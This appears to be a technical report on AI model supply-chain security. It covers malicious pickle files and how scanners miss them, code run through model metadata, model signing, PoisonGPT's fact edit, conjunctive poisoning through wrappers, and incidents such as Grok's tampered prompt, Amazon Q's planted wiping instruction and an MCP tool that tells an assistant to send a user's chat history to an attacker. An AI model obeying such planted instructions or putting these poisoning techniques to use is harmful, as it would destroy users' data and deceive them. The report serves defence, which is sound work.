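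Qin and colleagues compared three scanners on 715 files. Of these, 706 were harmless, and two contained attacks the researchers had designed themselves. PickleScan is the scanner that Hugging Face uses.

| Scanner | Type of list | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged, of those scanned | The two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden | 69.8% | 4.2% | Missed both |
| PickleScan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% | Flagged both |
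| Fickling | Permitted | 98.3% | 99.6% | Could not scan either |

Much of the difficulty in scanning model files comes from functions that have both legitimate and malicious uses. Python's getattr function, for example, fetches part of an object by name. YOLO models, a popular family of object detectors, use it to fetch the part of the network that processes an image, but an attacker could use it to fetch the function that runs system commands. A scanner that checks only whether getattr is present has to flag both uses or neither. Zhao and colleagues found getattr 3,775 times in model files and found no malicious uses.

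An attacker can also keep the dangerous code out of the scanned file. JFrog describes a model that Hugging Face's scanners marked as safe, although loading it made the computer download and load a second, malicious model.

### Files that a scanner and a loader read differently

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. The company called the technique "nullifAI". Both files contained a reverse shell, though ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the technique than a campaign against real users.

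PyTorch normally packs its pickle files in a ZIP archive, but the uploader had packed these files in 7z archives. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, which is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. The pickle instructions inside were also broken partway through, after the malicious part.

The break mattered because PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python runs each instruction as soon as it reads it. To test the difference, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that created a text file when loaded, and PickleScan raised an alarm as expected. The researchers then made the pickle invalid by adding one byte near the end. PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when it reached the extra byte, but it had already created the text file.

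ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files. Similar gaps remained. Qin and colleagues tested the three scanners on seven files that earlier researchers had packaged so that a machine learning library would find the pickle instructions but a scanner might not. None of the scanners could scan any of the files. The two attacks that Qin's team devised exploited a different gap. A pickle file can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table, and the file can change the table before the lookup. ModelScan could read both attack files but reported nothing wrong.

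DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, opens the file with the real loader to avoid the first problem. The library finds the pickle instructions, and DITTO simulates the risky ones instead of running them. It then passes a summary to a language model, which judges whether the functions have a legitimate purpose. On a test set of 1,051 files, including the 715 above, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones.

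That is a large improvement, but the researchers tested DITTO on a set they had assembled themselves, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt to it. An attacker might, for example, include text in the file that misleads the language model. As with backdoor scanners, most alarms would also still be false. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found (76 malicious models among roughly 363,000 that used pickle), DITTO would raise more than 30 false alarms for each real one.

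### Restricted loading

The loader itself can block calls to functions that are not on a permitted list. PyTorch introduced such a mode, called "weights only", in version 1.13 in late 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6 about two years later. A separate scanner can interpret a file differently from the loader, but this mode avoids that mismatch because the same program checks and loads the file.

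Some legitimate models need functions that the restricted mode does not allow. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted mode would not load. Users can add functions to the allowed list, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe. The maintainers of flair, a language-processing library, switched the restriction off so that their models would load.

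PickleBall, the alternative that Kellas and colleagues developed, analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models should need. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. The harmless models it failed to load included 36 of the 51 YOLO models.

In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed that a malicious file could run code even in the restricted "weights only" mode. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Promptfoo, a company whose scanner checks for it, rates it critical. Version 2.6 fixed it, but users of older versions were at risk even if they had turned the protection on themselves.

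Some libraries did not use the protection. Girnus (2025) described in *CVE-2025-23298* how NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec, a library for recommendation systems, loaded saved models unsafely, which could have let an attacker run code with full control of the machine.

### Code in the metadata

Three other libraries had a similar weakness, and two of them accepted only safetensors files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the flaws in January 2026:

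- NeMo, from NVIDIA, is a general framework for building AI models. It stores a settings file alongside the weights.
- Uni2TS, from Salesforce, supports models that forecast trends. It reads its settings from a separate JSON file.
- FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, processes images. It could read settings from a JSON file or from the metadata in the safetensors header.

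All three passed these settings to Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta, which builds a component from the name and inputs given in the settings. The libraries' programmers apparently expected the name to refer to part of a neural network, but Hydra accepted any Python function. An attacker could therefore name a function that runs commands and supply a command as its input. This had the same effect as pickle's import and call instructions. The safetensors loader worked correctly, since it delivered the metadata as text and other software then ran it.

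Palo Alto Networks notified the developers in April 2025. The FlexTok researchers fixed their code in June, Salesforce fixed its code on 31 July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. Unit 42 says NVIDIA and Salesforce rated their flaws "High". Aviatrix, a cloud security company, gives the flaws in the three libraries scores from 7.8 to 9.8, although a score of 9.8 would normally count as critical.

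Unit 42 had found no malicious files using these flaws as of December 2025, so TechRadar's headline *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* is misleading. Attackers did have an opportunity, however, because NeMo had apparently been vulnerable since at least 2020 and Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo's format.

NVIDIA's fix is stronger than Hydra's. Hydra's developers added a warning and a list of forbidden functions, but an attacker can get around the list by reaching the same function under another name. NVIDIA's fix checks what the name refers to and accepts only expected kinds of component. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way, so similar flaws may well exist elsewhere.

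### What an enterprise can do at import

An enterprise can begin by accepting weights only in formats that store plain data, such as safetensors. It should reject a pickle file even if a safetensors version is available in the same repository, because publishers often keep the old file and a program might load it by mistake. This rule has to cover the rest of the repository too. Staff should not run scripts that come with a model, as the victims of the fake Privacy Filter did, and the library that reads the settings should be a recent version that somebody has reviewed. (Some settings also include a chat template, which attackers can alter without adding a program; the next section covers this.)

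If a useful model exists only as a pickle file, the enterprise can convert it. Conversion requires loading the file, so the enterprise needs to do it on a separate machine with no network connection and no passwords, and erase the machine afterwards. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* recounts how, in 2024, HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model that could take over Hugging Face's conversion service while the service was converting it. An attacker could then have stolen the service's access token and proposed changes to other people's models in the service's name.

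The converted file contains no pickle instructions, but malicious code could have altered the weights during the conversion. Any backdoor trained into the model also survives. The publisher's signature does not match the new file, so the enterprise has to sign it itself.

Approved models can then go into an internal registry, and developers' computers can block downloads from public registries. Ant Group's copy of Hugging Face worked partly this way, giving the company one place to scan everything. Before approving a model, staff should check the publisher's exact account name, which would have shown that Open-OSS was not OpenAI. The registry should also keep the exact version that staff approved, so that the publisher's later changes don't reach users automatically. Blocking public downloads would also stop the attack in which one model fetched a malicious second model.

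Finally, the enterprise can load every model in an environment without internet access or secrets, on the assumption that some malicious file will get through. A reverse shell is useless there because it cannot connect to the attacker, and the fake Privacy Filter script could not have downloaded its malware. Malicious code could still delete or alter any files it can reach, so the environment should have access to as few files as possible.

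A trial run in such an environment does not prove that a file is harmless. The malware HiddenLayer analysed checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine or test environment, as many malicious programs do to hide from researchers. The restrictions therefore need to stay in place when the model goes into service. A model that answers customers' questions must receive requests and return replies, but it rarely needs to open connections of its own.

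## Signing models, 2023 to 2026: proving that weights are unchanged

In 2023 the company Mithril Security changed one fact in a language model and uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under a name that differed by one letter from the real developer's. The attack needed no malicious code, so a safer file format would not have stopped it.

### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. They used a published technique called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a chosen fact without a new training run.

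ROME alters one table of weights, W, inside the network. When the model processes a subject such as "the first man who landed on the moon", it multiplies W by a list of numbers k that represents the subject, and the result influences what the model writes next. ROME replaces W with

W + uvᵀ

where u and v are two more lists of numbers. The extra term adds u to the result, multiplied by the single number v·k. The technique picks v so that v·k is close to zero for most subjects but not for the chosen one, and picks u so that the chosen subject leads to the new answer. Other facts stay almost as they were.

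On a benchmark called ToxiGen, the accuracy of the altered model differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hateful text, so it was never likely to reveal a change about the moon. A broad test of general knowledge would probably have missed it too, because one wrong answer among thousands hardly moves a score. (Mithril was about to launch a product for tracing where models come from, so it had an interest in the result.)

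The researchers uploaded the model as "EleuterAI", without the h. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real page, so the trick relied on users misreading or mistyping the name. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a warning that it was for research and was not the real EleutherAI, but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril revealed what it had done.

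A signature could have stopped the impersonation. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B, and a school's software accepted only models with EleutherAI's signature, the software would have rejected Mithril's version, whatever its name. But if Mithril had signed its version with its own key, a school that accepted any valid signature would have installed it. Checking signatures would not have shown that the model's answer about the moon was wrong.

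### From Google's proposal to a common format

In October 2023, Google proposed using Sigstore to sign models and SLSA to record how developers trained them. It argued that training resembles a software build, with the dataset as a dependency, so the same tools should suit both. Google expected signatures to make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because an altered model would either fail verification or carry a signature traceable to the attacker. However, tracing the signature may not identify the attacker, who can sign with an email account opened for the purpose.

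Provenance records were the harder part of the proposal. Google's experimental tool for them was meant for smaller models. Google suggested running training on existing build platforms where the work needs no specialised AI chips, which rules out large language models. A recipient also cannot easily check a training record by repeating the work, as software teams do when they compile a program twice and compare the results. Huynh and Hardouin point out that random variation in graphics processors and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the weights, and that a second training run would often cost too much.

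Signing developed faster. The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), which Maruseac and colleagues introduced in 2025, works with any type of model file. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends the format and gives the reasons for its design. CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, and the paper's contributors include engineers from Google, NVIDIA, IBM and Microsoft. The procedure has five steps:

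1. **Hash every file.** The publisher's software hashes the weights, configuration, tokenizer and anything else in the release. For very large files it can hash pieces separately, so that several processors share the work.
2. **Build the manifest.** The software lists the files and their hashes in a fixed order and layout, because the same list in a different order would have a different hash. It can also compute one "root" hash that identifies the whole model.
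3. **Sign the manifest.** The publisher can use a Sigstore identity, a certificate from a company's own system, or a plain key pair.
4. **Store the signature separately.** The manifest and signature go into a file of their own. Putting them inside the model file would mean changing every model format, and new formats keep appearing.
5. **Verify before loading.** The recipient's software checks that it trusts the signer, verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. It loads the model only if everything matches.

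If the third step uses a plain key pair, the recipient has to obtain the public key by a route that the attacker cannot alter. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, which anybody can make in EleutherAI's name.

CoSAI advises recipients to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it, because someone could alter the stored copy in between. Recipients may check only the files they will use, which saves time when a repository offers the same model in several formats, but this is safe only if the software cannot load an unchecked file by mistake. An attacker might also add a file that the manifest does not list, so CoSAI suggests that registries reject uploads containing unlisted files.

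### Three levels of maturity

CoSAI divides model signing into three levels, which organisations can adopt one after another.

| Level | What the signatures cover | Question a recipient could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artefact integrity | The model's files, treated as sealed objects | Is this the model that the publisher signed? |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The links between a model and the models or data it came from | Which base model did the publisher start from? |
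| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Detailed statements about training, testing and compliance, in a form that software can read | Did the developer train it on a dataset that we prohibit? |

At the third level, a company's software can enforce rules automatically, for example by refusing any model without a signed test score above a threshold. Other organisations can add statements too, so an independent laboratory could sign its test results for someone else's model.

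These levels measure how much the signatures cover, whereas SLSA's build levels measure how hard a record is to falsify. If a developer signs a level 3 statement that they removed poisoned data, recipients have only the developer's word for it unless an independent system recorded the work. CoSAI accepts this and leaves recipients to decide whose statements to believe, and to stop trusting a signer found to have made a false one. This deters companies with a reputation to lose, but does little to deter an attacker who plans to use an identity only once.

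### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA says in CoSAI's paper that all its own models in its NGC catalogue have had OMS signatures since March 2025, and that this made NGC the first major model registry to offer verifiable models on a large scale. The statement does not include the number of customers who verify the signatures.

Hugging Face matters more for the wider public because so many publishers use it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) says that its model pages can include a hash of each file if the publisher supplies one, but that users have no certain way to verify the information on these pages. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) says that open platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which prioritise easy sharing, do not uniformly enforce signing. Google's 2023 plan included badges for signed models on registries, and verification built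 into the functions that load a model. Built-in verification is probably more important, since the unnoticed hash mismatch in the Caffe Model Zoo suggests that few people check by hand.

Because adoption is partial, a company that rejects every unsigned model denies its staff most of the models they want to use. CoSAI recommends that systems "gracefully degrade" to simpler checks when a supplier provides less information. An attacker could exploit this by deleting a model's signature or attestation, so that the recipient's software applies only the simpler checks. To prevent this, the company can keep a list of publishers that normally sign, and reject any unsigned model published in their names.

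### Hashing models above 100 GB

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, and the recipient has to hash all of it. Standard SHA-256 processes a file in order, so multiple processors cannot share the work unless the software splits the file into pieces.

Estimates of the delay vary. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that an ordinary processor can take several minutes for 100 GB. Their other estimate, 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, works out at only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, took up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. At the slowest speed, 100 GB would take about five minutes.

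A few minutes hardly matter for a server that loads a model once and runs for a month. They matter more for a service that starts extra machines when demand rises, or for a company that wants to check its models before every use. Gan and Ghodsi argue for frequent checks because insiders can alter a model after the first check. They cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

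Their system, Sentry, does the hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model:

1. The software loads the weights into the GPU's memory.
2. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of small processing units hash the blocks at the same time.
3. It combines the results in pairs, as Sigstore's log does, until one hash is left.
4. It checks this hash against the signed one.

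The weights of different layers end up scattered around the GPU's memory. Copying them into one place before hashing would have needed another 8.6 GB of memory for GPT2-XL. Hashing them in place needed only 54 MB and was usually faster. Hashing in place on the GPU was between 11 and 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on the main processor. The highest figure was for SHA3, a newer algorithm than SHA-256. For SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions to speed up, the best result with GPT2-XL was about 52 times as fast.

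These comparisons probably overstate the GPU's advantage. The baseline hashed the data sequentially, although the test machine's main processor had 64 cores and OMS already allows software to hash pieces of a file in parallel. GPT2-XL is also less than a tenth the size of a 100 GB model and fits easily on one GPU. Sentry supports only NVIDIA GPUs.

Another weakness is that Sentry hashes weights only after the software has loaded them. If they came in a malicious pickle file, the attacker's code would have run before the check began. An enterprise would still need a safe format or an earlier check of the file.

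Sentry can also verify training data. Developers often mix several datasets and shuffle the examples, which would change an ordinary hash. Sentry instead adds up the hashes of the individual examples and discards any overflow. If three images had the hashes 7, 4 and 9 and the software kept only the last digit, the total would be 0 in any order. Removing the second image would change the total to 6, and the software would not need to hash the others again. In tests, Sentry loaded, checked and prepared images up to 27 times as fast as a system using the main processor, and text up to 10 times as fast. However, the total is complete only after the last example has been processed. By then the model may have trained on altered data, and the developer would have to discard the run.

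Spoczynski and Melara of Intel target larger models and GPUs from several manufacturers. They want to prevent an attacker from altering a model after it is checked on the main processor but before it runs on a GPU. They use a tree of hashes, so when a developer changes part of a model, the software needs to recompute only the affected branches.

The paper claims to cut the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds but gives no measured times. At the 32 GB per second it quotes for the connection between main memory and a GPU, moving the data takes at least three seconds, so hashing cannot finish sooner.

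The design does not always close the gap between checking a model and loading it, either. If a model is too big for the GPU's memory, the software loads, hashes and deletes one piece at a time. It then has to load the whole model again to run it, and an attacker could change the file after the check and before the reload. The paper's sample PyTorch code has the same flaw for models of any size, since it reads the file once to check it and again to load it. Spoczynski and Melara list proof from the hardware that the check ran correctly as a future feature, which depends on new Intel technology.

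### Models made from other models

Many users only run versions of a model that somebody has fine-tuned, merged with another model (for example by averaging the weights) or quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight to save memory). All three processes produce new files with new hashes, so the original developer's signature cannot verify them.

CoSAI recommends that whoever makes a new model from an existing one first verify the existing model, then sign the new one together with a record of where it came from. Suppose a laboratory signs a base model, a hospital supplier fine-tunes it, and a volunteer quantises the supplier's version to run on laptops. A doctor who downloads the volunteer's version needs all three signatures, and the records linking them, to trace it back to the laboratory's model. If the supplier signed nothing, the volunteer can prove which file he started from, but not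 that it was derived from the laboratory's model.

Checking many signatures is fast. Sentry verified the signatures for 128 data sources in 128 milliseconds, although Spoczynski and Melara warn that verification could become a bottleneck for models with dozens of contributors. Deciding which contributors to trust takes much longer than checking their signatures.

A signed link also does not prove that the new model differs from the old one only in the way its maker describes. The volunteer could edit a fact with ROME before quantising. Simple quantisation is little more than rounding, so a recipient could probably repeat it on the supplier's file and compare hashes. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, for the same reasons that the original training is.

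Sentry can hash each layer separately, which would help an investigator locate a change. ROME alters a single layer, so comparing PoisonGPT's layer hashes with the original model's would have shown which layer had changed, but not what the change did. The method does not help after quantisation, because rounding changes the stored form of nearly every layer.

Some developers distribute an adapter instead, a small file of extra weights that the software adds to an unchanged base model. The base model's signature remains valid, which may give users false confidence. An edit like PoisonGPT's is a small addition to the weights, so an attacker could publish it as an adapter for the genuine, signed GPT-J-6B. The adapter needs its own signature, and someone has to approve using the adapter and base model together.

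### Signed weights and unsigned templates

The text around a model can change its behaviour as much as its weights can. A chat template, for example, arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages in the format the model expects. Templates can contain conditions, so an attacker could add one that inserts a hidden instruction whenever a user mentions a certain bank. The signature on the weights would still be valid because the weights would be unchanged.

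Arif and colleagues tested a related attack, which they call conjunctive poisoning. It uses a wrapper, the code that builds the prompt and formats the model's answer, and a metadata file of settings that the wrapper reads. Each looks fairly harmless on its own:

1. The attacker hides an invisible marker in the wrapper.
2. The attacker puts two values in the metadata. One is a code computed from the marker and a secret key, and the other is a hash of the wrapper, ignoring spaces and comments.
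3. When the application runs, the wrapper computes both values again.
4. If both match, the wrapper alters the model's answer before the user sees it. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

Anyone reading the metadata sees only hashes, which look like a security feature. The researchers tried the attack on fifteen models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they could reach only through an online service. The alteration was a harmless visible banner. The table shows the range across models in how often the altered output appeared.

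| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 90% to 100% |
| Inspecting the metadata | 71% to 80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 69% to 78% |
| Filtering prompts and answers | 66% to 76% |
| Signing the weights or packages, but not the wrapper and metadata | 73% to 82% |

The last row is odd because a signature on the weights shouldn't affect an attack that leaves them unchanged, yet success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. Arif and colleagues attribute failures to formatting, how their software read the answers, and filtering by the defences, but signing doesn't filter anything. It is safest to conclude only that signing just the weights doesn't stop the attack, and not to rely on the exact percentages.

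Ordinary tests would not have revealed the wrapper. Accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 91.3% to 90.8%, and most other scores changed just as little. The researchers also put a demonstration application on Hugging Face, and it triggered no security warning.

A practical difficulty with the attack is that the published files do not contain the secret key, so somebody has to supply it on the machine where the application runs. An attacker who can do that may have easier options. An attacker willing to accept a higher risk of discovery could omit the key and put a plain condition in the wrapper.

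Arif and colleagues state that the attack is "prevented by construction" if a defender signs the whole bundle, including the weights, wrapper and metadata, and verifies it when the model runs. This is true if the attacker changes a bundle that someone else has signed. But in their scenario, a malicious developer combines a genuine model with an altered wrapper, uploads the package again, and could sign the whole bundle. The victim is safe only if they insist on a signature from the original publisher or from a colleague who has reviewed the wrapper.

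OMS can already cover every file in a release with one signature, so a publisher that keeps the chat template in the model's folder can protect it without a separate signature. Wrappers are harder to protect because application developers often copy them from a separate example and then edit them. Arif and colleagues propose software that hashes the wrapper while the application is in use, compares it with an approved version and records which version handled each answer. In their tests, this added less than 0.5% to the response time. The method depends on the approved version being clean to begin with.

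### Models poisoned before signing

Signing the weights also depends on a clean starting point, because a publisher can unknowingly sign a model that is already poisoned. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again on publication. Comparing the two signatures would reveal changes an insider made to the weights in between, but not changes to the training data or the training program.

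Signed test results would not help much against a change as narrow as PoisonGPT's. The publisher could truthfully sign the altered model's ToxiGen score, and it would be almost the same as the original's.

CoSAI overstates the legal protection signing gives producers when it claims that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature can show that a faulty copy is not the one the producer released, but if the producer did release a poisoned model, the signature is evidence against the producer. Signatures are more useful to investigators after the poisoning has been discovered. The hashes in the manifest identify the affected release even if someone has renamed it, and if users have kept lineage records, investigators can trace the models made from it.

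## Changes to AI services in operation, 2025 to 2026: prompts, tools and silent model swaps

Once a model is in service, an intruder or a disobedient employee can change its behaviour by editing the system prompt or connecting the model to different tools. The signature on the weights stays valid, as it does when someone alters a chat template. Unlike people who download a model, customers of an online service never receive the weights, so they can't use a hash to check whether the provider has swapped one model for another.

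### Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to users on the social network X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

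xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but the person responsible had circumvented it, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI did not say who this was or how they did it. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and, as The Decoder (2025) reported, to monitor the bot around the clock.

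Something similar had happened in February, when Grok blocked search results containing claims that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

xAI did publish the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the published text did not always match what Grok was using. On 7 July, an update to other code brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Grok posted antisemitic replies, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then quoted the instructions it blamed, including a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically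 correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line was missing from the history of published prompts. xAI was updating that history by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it went into use.

xAI published some later fixes promptly. One of them, which Willison (2025) quotes, told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. However, xAI's GitHub page showed in September 2026 that the company had updated other projects that month but had not updated the prompts since 18 November 2025. It seems unlikely that Grok's real prompts stayed the same for ten months. Willison (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major AI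 lab that publishes the prompts for its chat systems.

Even a regularly updated page of published prompts shows only what the company chose to upload. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and they do not apply to customers who connect to the model through their own software. Outsiders also cannot check whether xAI introduced the stricter review it promised.

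### Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Users had installed the extension more than 950,000 times, according to Red Hot Cyber. In July 2025, Amazon released a version containing an outsider's instruction to wipe the user's computer to a near-factory state and delete the user's cloud resources. 404 Media revealed this in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

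AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, explained how the attacker got in, and Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieced together the rest from public records:

1. The attacker proposed a change to one of Amazon's public repositories. Amazon's build service automatically built the proposal, which meant running the attacker's code.
2. That code read the build machine's memory and extracted an access token that could write to the repository.
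3. On 13 July, the attacker edited a file that a different account had added to the repository earlier that day. The edited file launched Amazon Q with the malicious instruction, and told it to trust all tools and ask the user nothing.
4. Twenty minutes later, the attacker altered the packaging script to copy this file into the extension. The script did so only in production builds, so test builds stayed clean.
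5. On 17 July, Amazon released the result as version 1.84.0.

The attacker claimed to have made the original proposal in late June. Zenity Labs found no repository activity that month from the account that later added the malicious code, so the attacker may have used another account.

The instruction did no known damage. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing. Wiz's *CodeBreach* says the code executed on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Both could be right if the extension ran the attacker's code but a faulty command inside it failed to start the assistant. The attacker told 404 Media that the fault was deliberate and the code was a warning about Amazon's poor security, a claim SC Media also quotes. Nobody can verify the motive, but a working version could have reached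 the same users.

Amazon replaced the stolen token, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0 on 19 July. It also withdrew version 1.84.0, but could not remove copies that people had already installed. So in a bulletin on 23 July, hours after 404 Media's story, it asked users to update and published the hash of 1.84.0 to help them find it.

Amazon's repair to the build service added protection against reading tokens from memory but overlooked one process. In August, Wiz used that process to take a token for a much more widely used Amazon library. Amazon has since protected that process too, and added an option to require approval before the service builds an outsider's proposal. Wiz considers this approval the stronger defence because the tokens are still in the build machine's memory.

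### Tools that change after approval

An assistant can also receive a malicious instruction from a tool that its user has approved. Many assistants connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server sends the assistant a plain-language description of each tool it offers. These descriptions guide when and how the model uses each tool, so they work much like additions to the system prompt.

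In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that exploits this, according to a summary by PolicyLayer. The researchers built a server offering a tool that returned a random fact of the day. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, would see a harmless description and approve the tool. The next time the server started, it sent a different description containing instructions for the assistant to forward the user's chat history to the attacker's number through the user's separate WhatsApp connection. The fact tool did not need access to WhatsApp, because the assistant already had it. The demonstration did not expose any real user's messages.

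Attackers can also change the program behind a tool. Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?* reports Check Point researchers' finding that Cursor continued to trust an approved configuration after somebody had replaced the command it ran. An expert quoted by ReversingLabs said that MCP did not require a new approval when a tool's description changed or provide a hash to detect the change.

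The assistant's software can add the missing check by recording the tool's version and a hash of its name, description and accepted inputs when the user approves it. Before loading the tool again, the software recomputes the hash. If it has changed, the software blocks the tool and shows the user what is different. FlowHunt's *MCP Tool Poisoning and Rug Pulls* gives sample code for this comparison. The approved hashes need to be stored where the tool's supplier can't edit them.

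This check would have stopped the WhatsApp demonstration, but it covers only what the software hashes. If the tool's program is on the user's own computer, the software can hash that too, which would have caught the swapped command in Cursor. If the program runs on the supplier's server, the supplier can change it and still send the same description. The user then has to limit what the tool can receive and treat its answers as possibly poisoned, like documents in a retrieval system. Pinning also requires the user to approve every legitimate update, and a user who sees these requests daily will probably stop reading them.

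### Change control for prompts, settings and tools

Software teams have long used change control for code. A bank with a customer service chatbot could apply it to the prompt, the settings and the list of tools as follows:

1. The bank keeps all three in a repository with a version history, which records who changed what and when.
2. The repository rejects any change until a second person has approved it.
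3. The release pipeline signs a manifest of the approved files. The chatbot's servers refuse any configuration without a valid signature.
4. The servers give the new configuration to 1% of customers first, and staff compare the answers and complaints with everyone else's.
5. If something is wrong, staff return to the previous signed configuration in one step.
6. Each server reports the hash of the configuration it is using to a log outside the chatbot team's control. Every log entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain.

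Signed configuration is the best fit for the May incident, where xAI had a review rule that somebody could get around. The servers would have rejected any unsigned prompt, even from a person with direct access to them. That person would have to be unable to reach the signing key or change the server code that checks signatures, since an insider could otherwise switch the check off.

The July incident is harder to guard against because the instructions came in through a change to other code. A reviewer looking only at the prompt file would have missed them, and the file's signature would have been valid. To catch such a change, the servers would have to check the prompt after all the code has added its parts and before the user's message goes in. A staged release would have limited the harm whatever the cause. Suppose a chatbot writes 500,000 replies a day and a bad update makes 1 in 1,000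 of them offensive. If the update goes to all users, they will see about 500 offensive replies in a day. If it goes to 1% of them, they will see about five, though somebody has to notice those five before the update goes to everyone.

For Amazon Q, the most useful control would have been a second approval that applied to automated accounts as well as people. An attacker with the stolen token could then have proposed the malicious changes but not added them without approval. This works only if the token can't be used to change the approval rules. The token Wiz obtained could be used to appoint a new administrator, who could then approve anything. AWS therefore advises customers to remove write permission from build tokens unless they need it, and not to run automatic builds on proposals from untrusted people. Signing the extension would have helped no more than signing SolarWinds' update did,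 and a staged release might not have revealed a command that failed silently.

Amazon's version history had recorded both malicious changes, but the company still released them. The history was more useful afterwards, although somebody had deleted parts of the evidence, including a repository label that the packaging script relied on. Zenity Labs recovered the deleted parts from GH Archive, an independent record of public GitHub activity. A private repository has no such outside record unless the company sets one up, which is the main reason to keep the log where the people making changes can't edit it.

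### Detecting a changed model from its answers

None of these controls help a customer who suspects the provider of changing the model. The customer can only send prompts and study the answers. Because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, two answers to the same prompt may differ even if nothing has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore uses a statistical test to compare a set of answers from the provider with a set from a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether both could have come from the same model.

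The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test compares only answers to the same prompt, and combines three averages:

distance = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the provider's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the provider answers with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two answers in each set have the same word at two positions. Of the four pairs with one answer from each set, two match at one position and two match at none, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero with enough answers.

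To decide whether a distance is suspiciously large, the tester repeatedly draws two sets from the trusted copy and records the distance between them. If only 1% of these distances are at least as large as the provider's, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, for a total of 250 answers from each of the two models being compared. The test detected quantised models and models with watermarked output in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after one pass through 1,000 examples. It detected fine-tuning on code even though the prompts were taken from Wikipedia.

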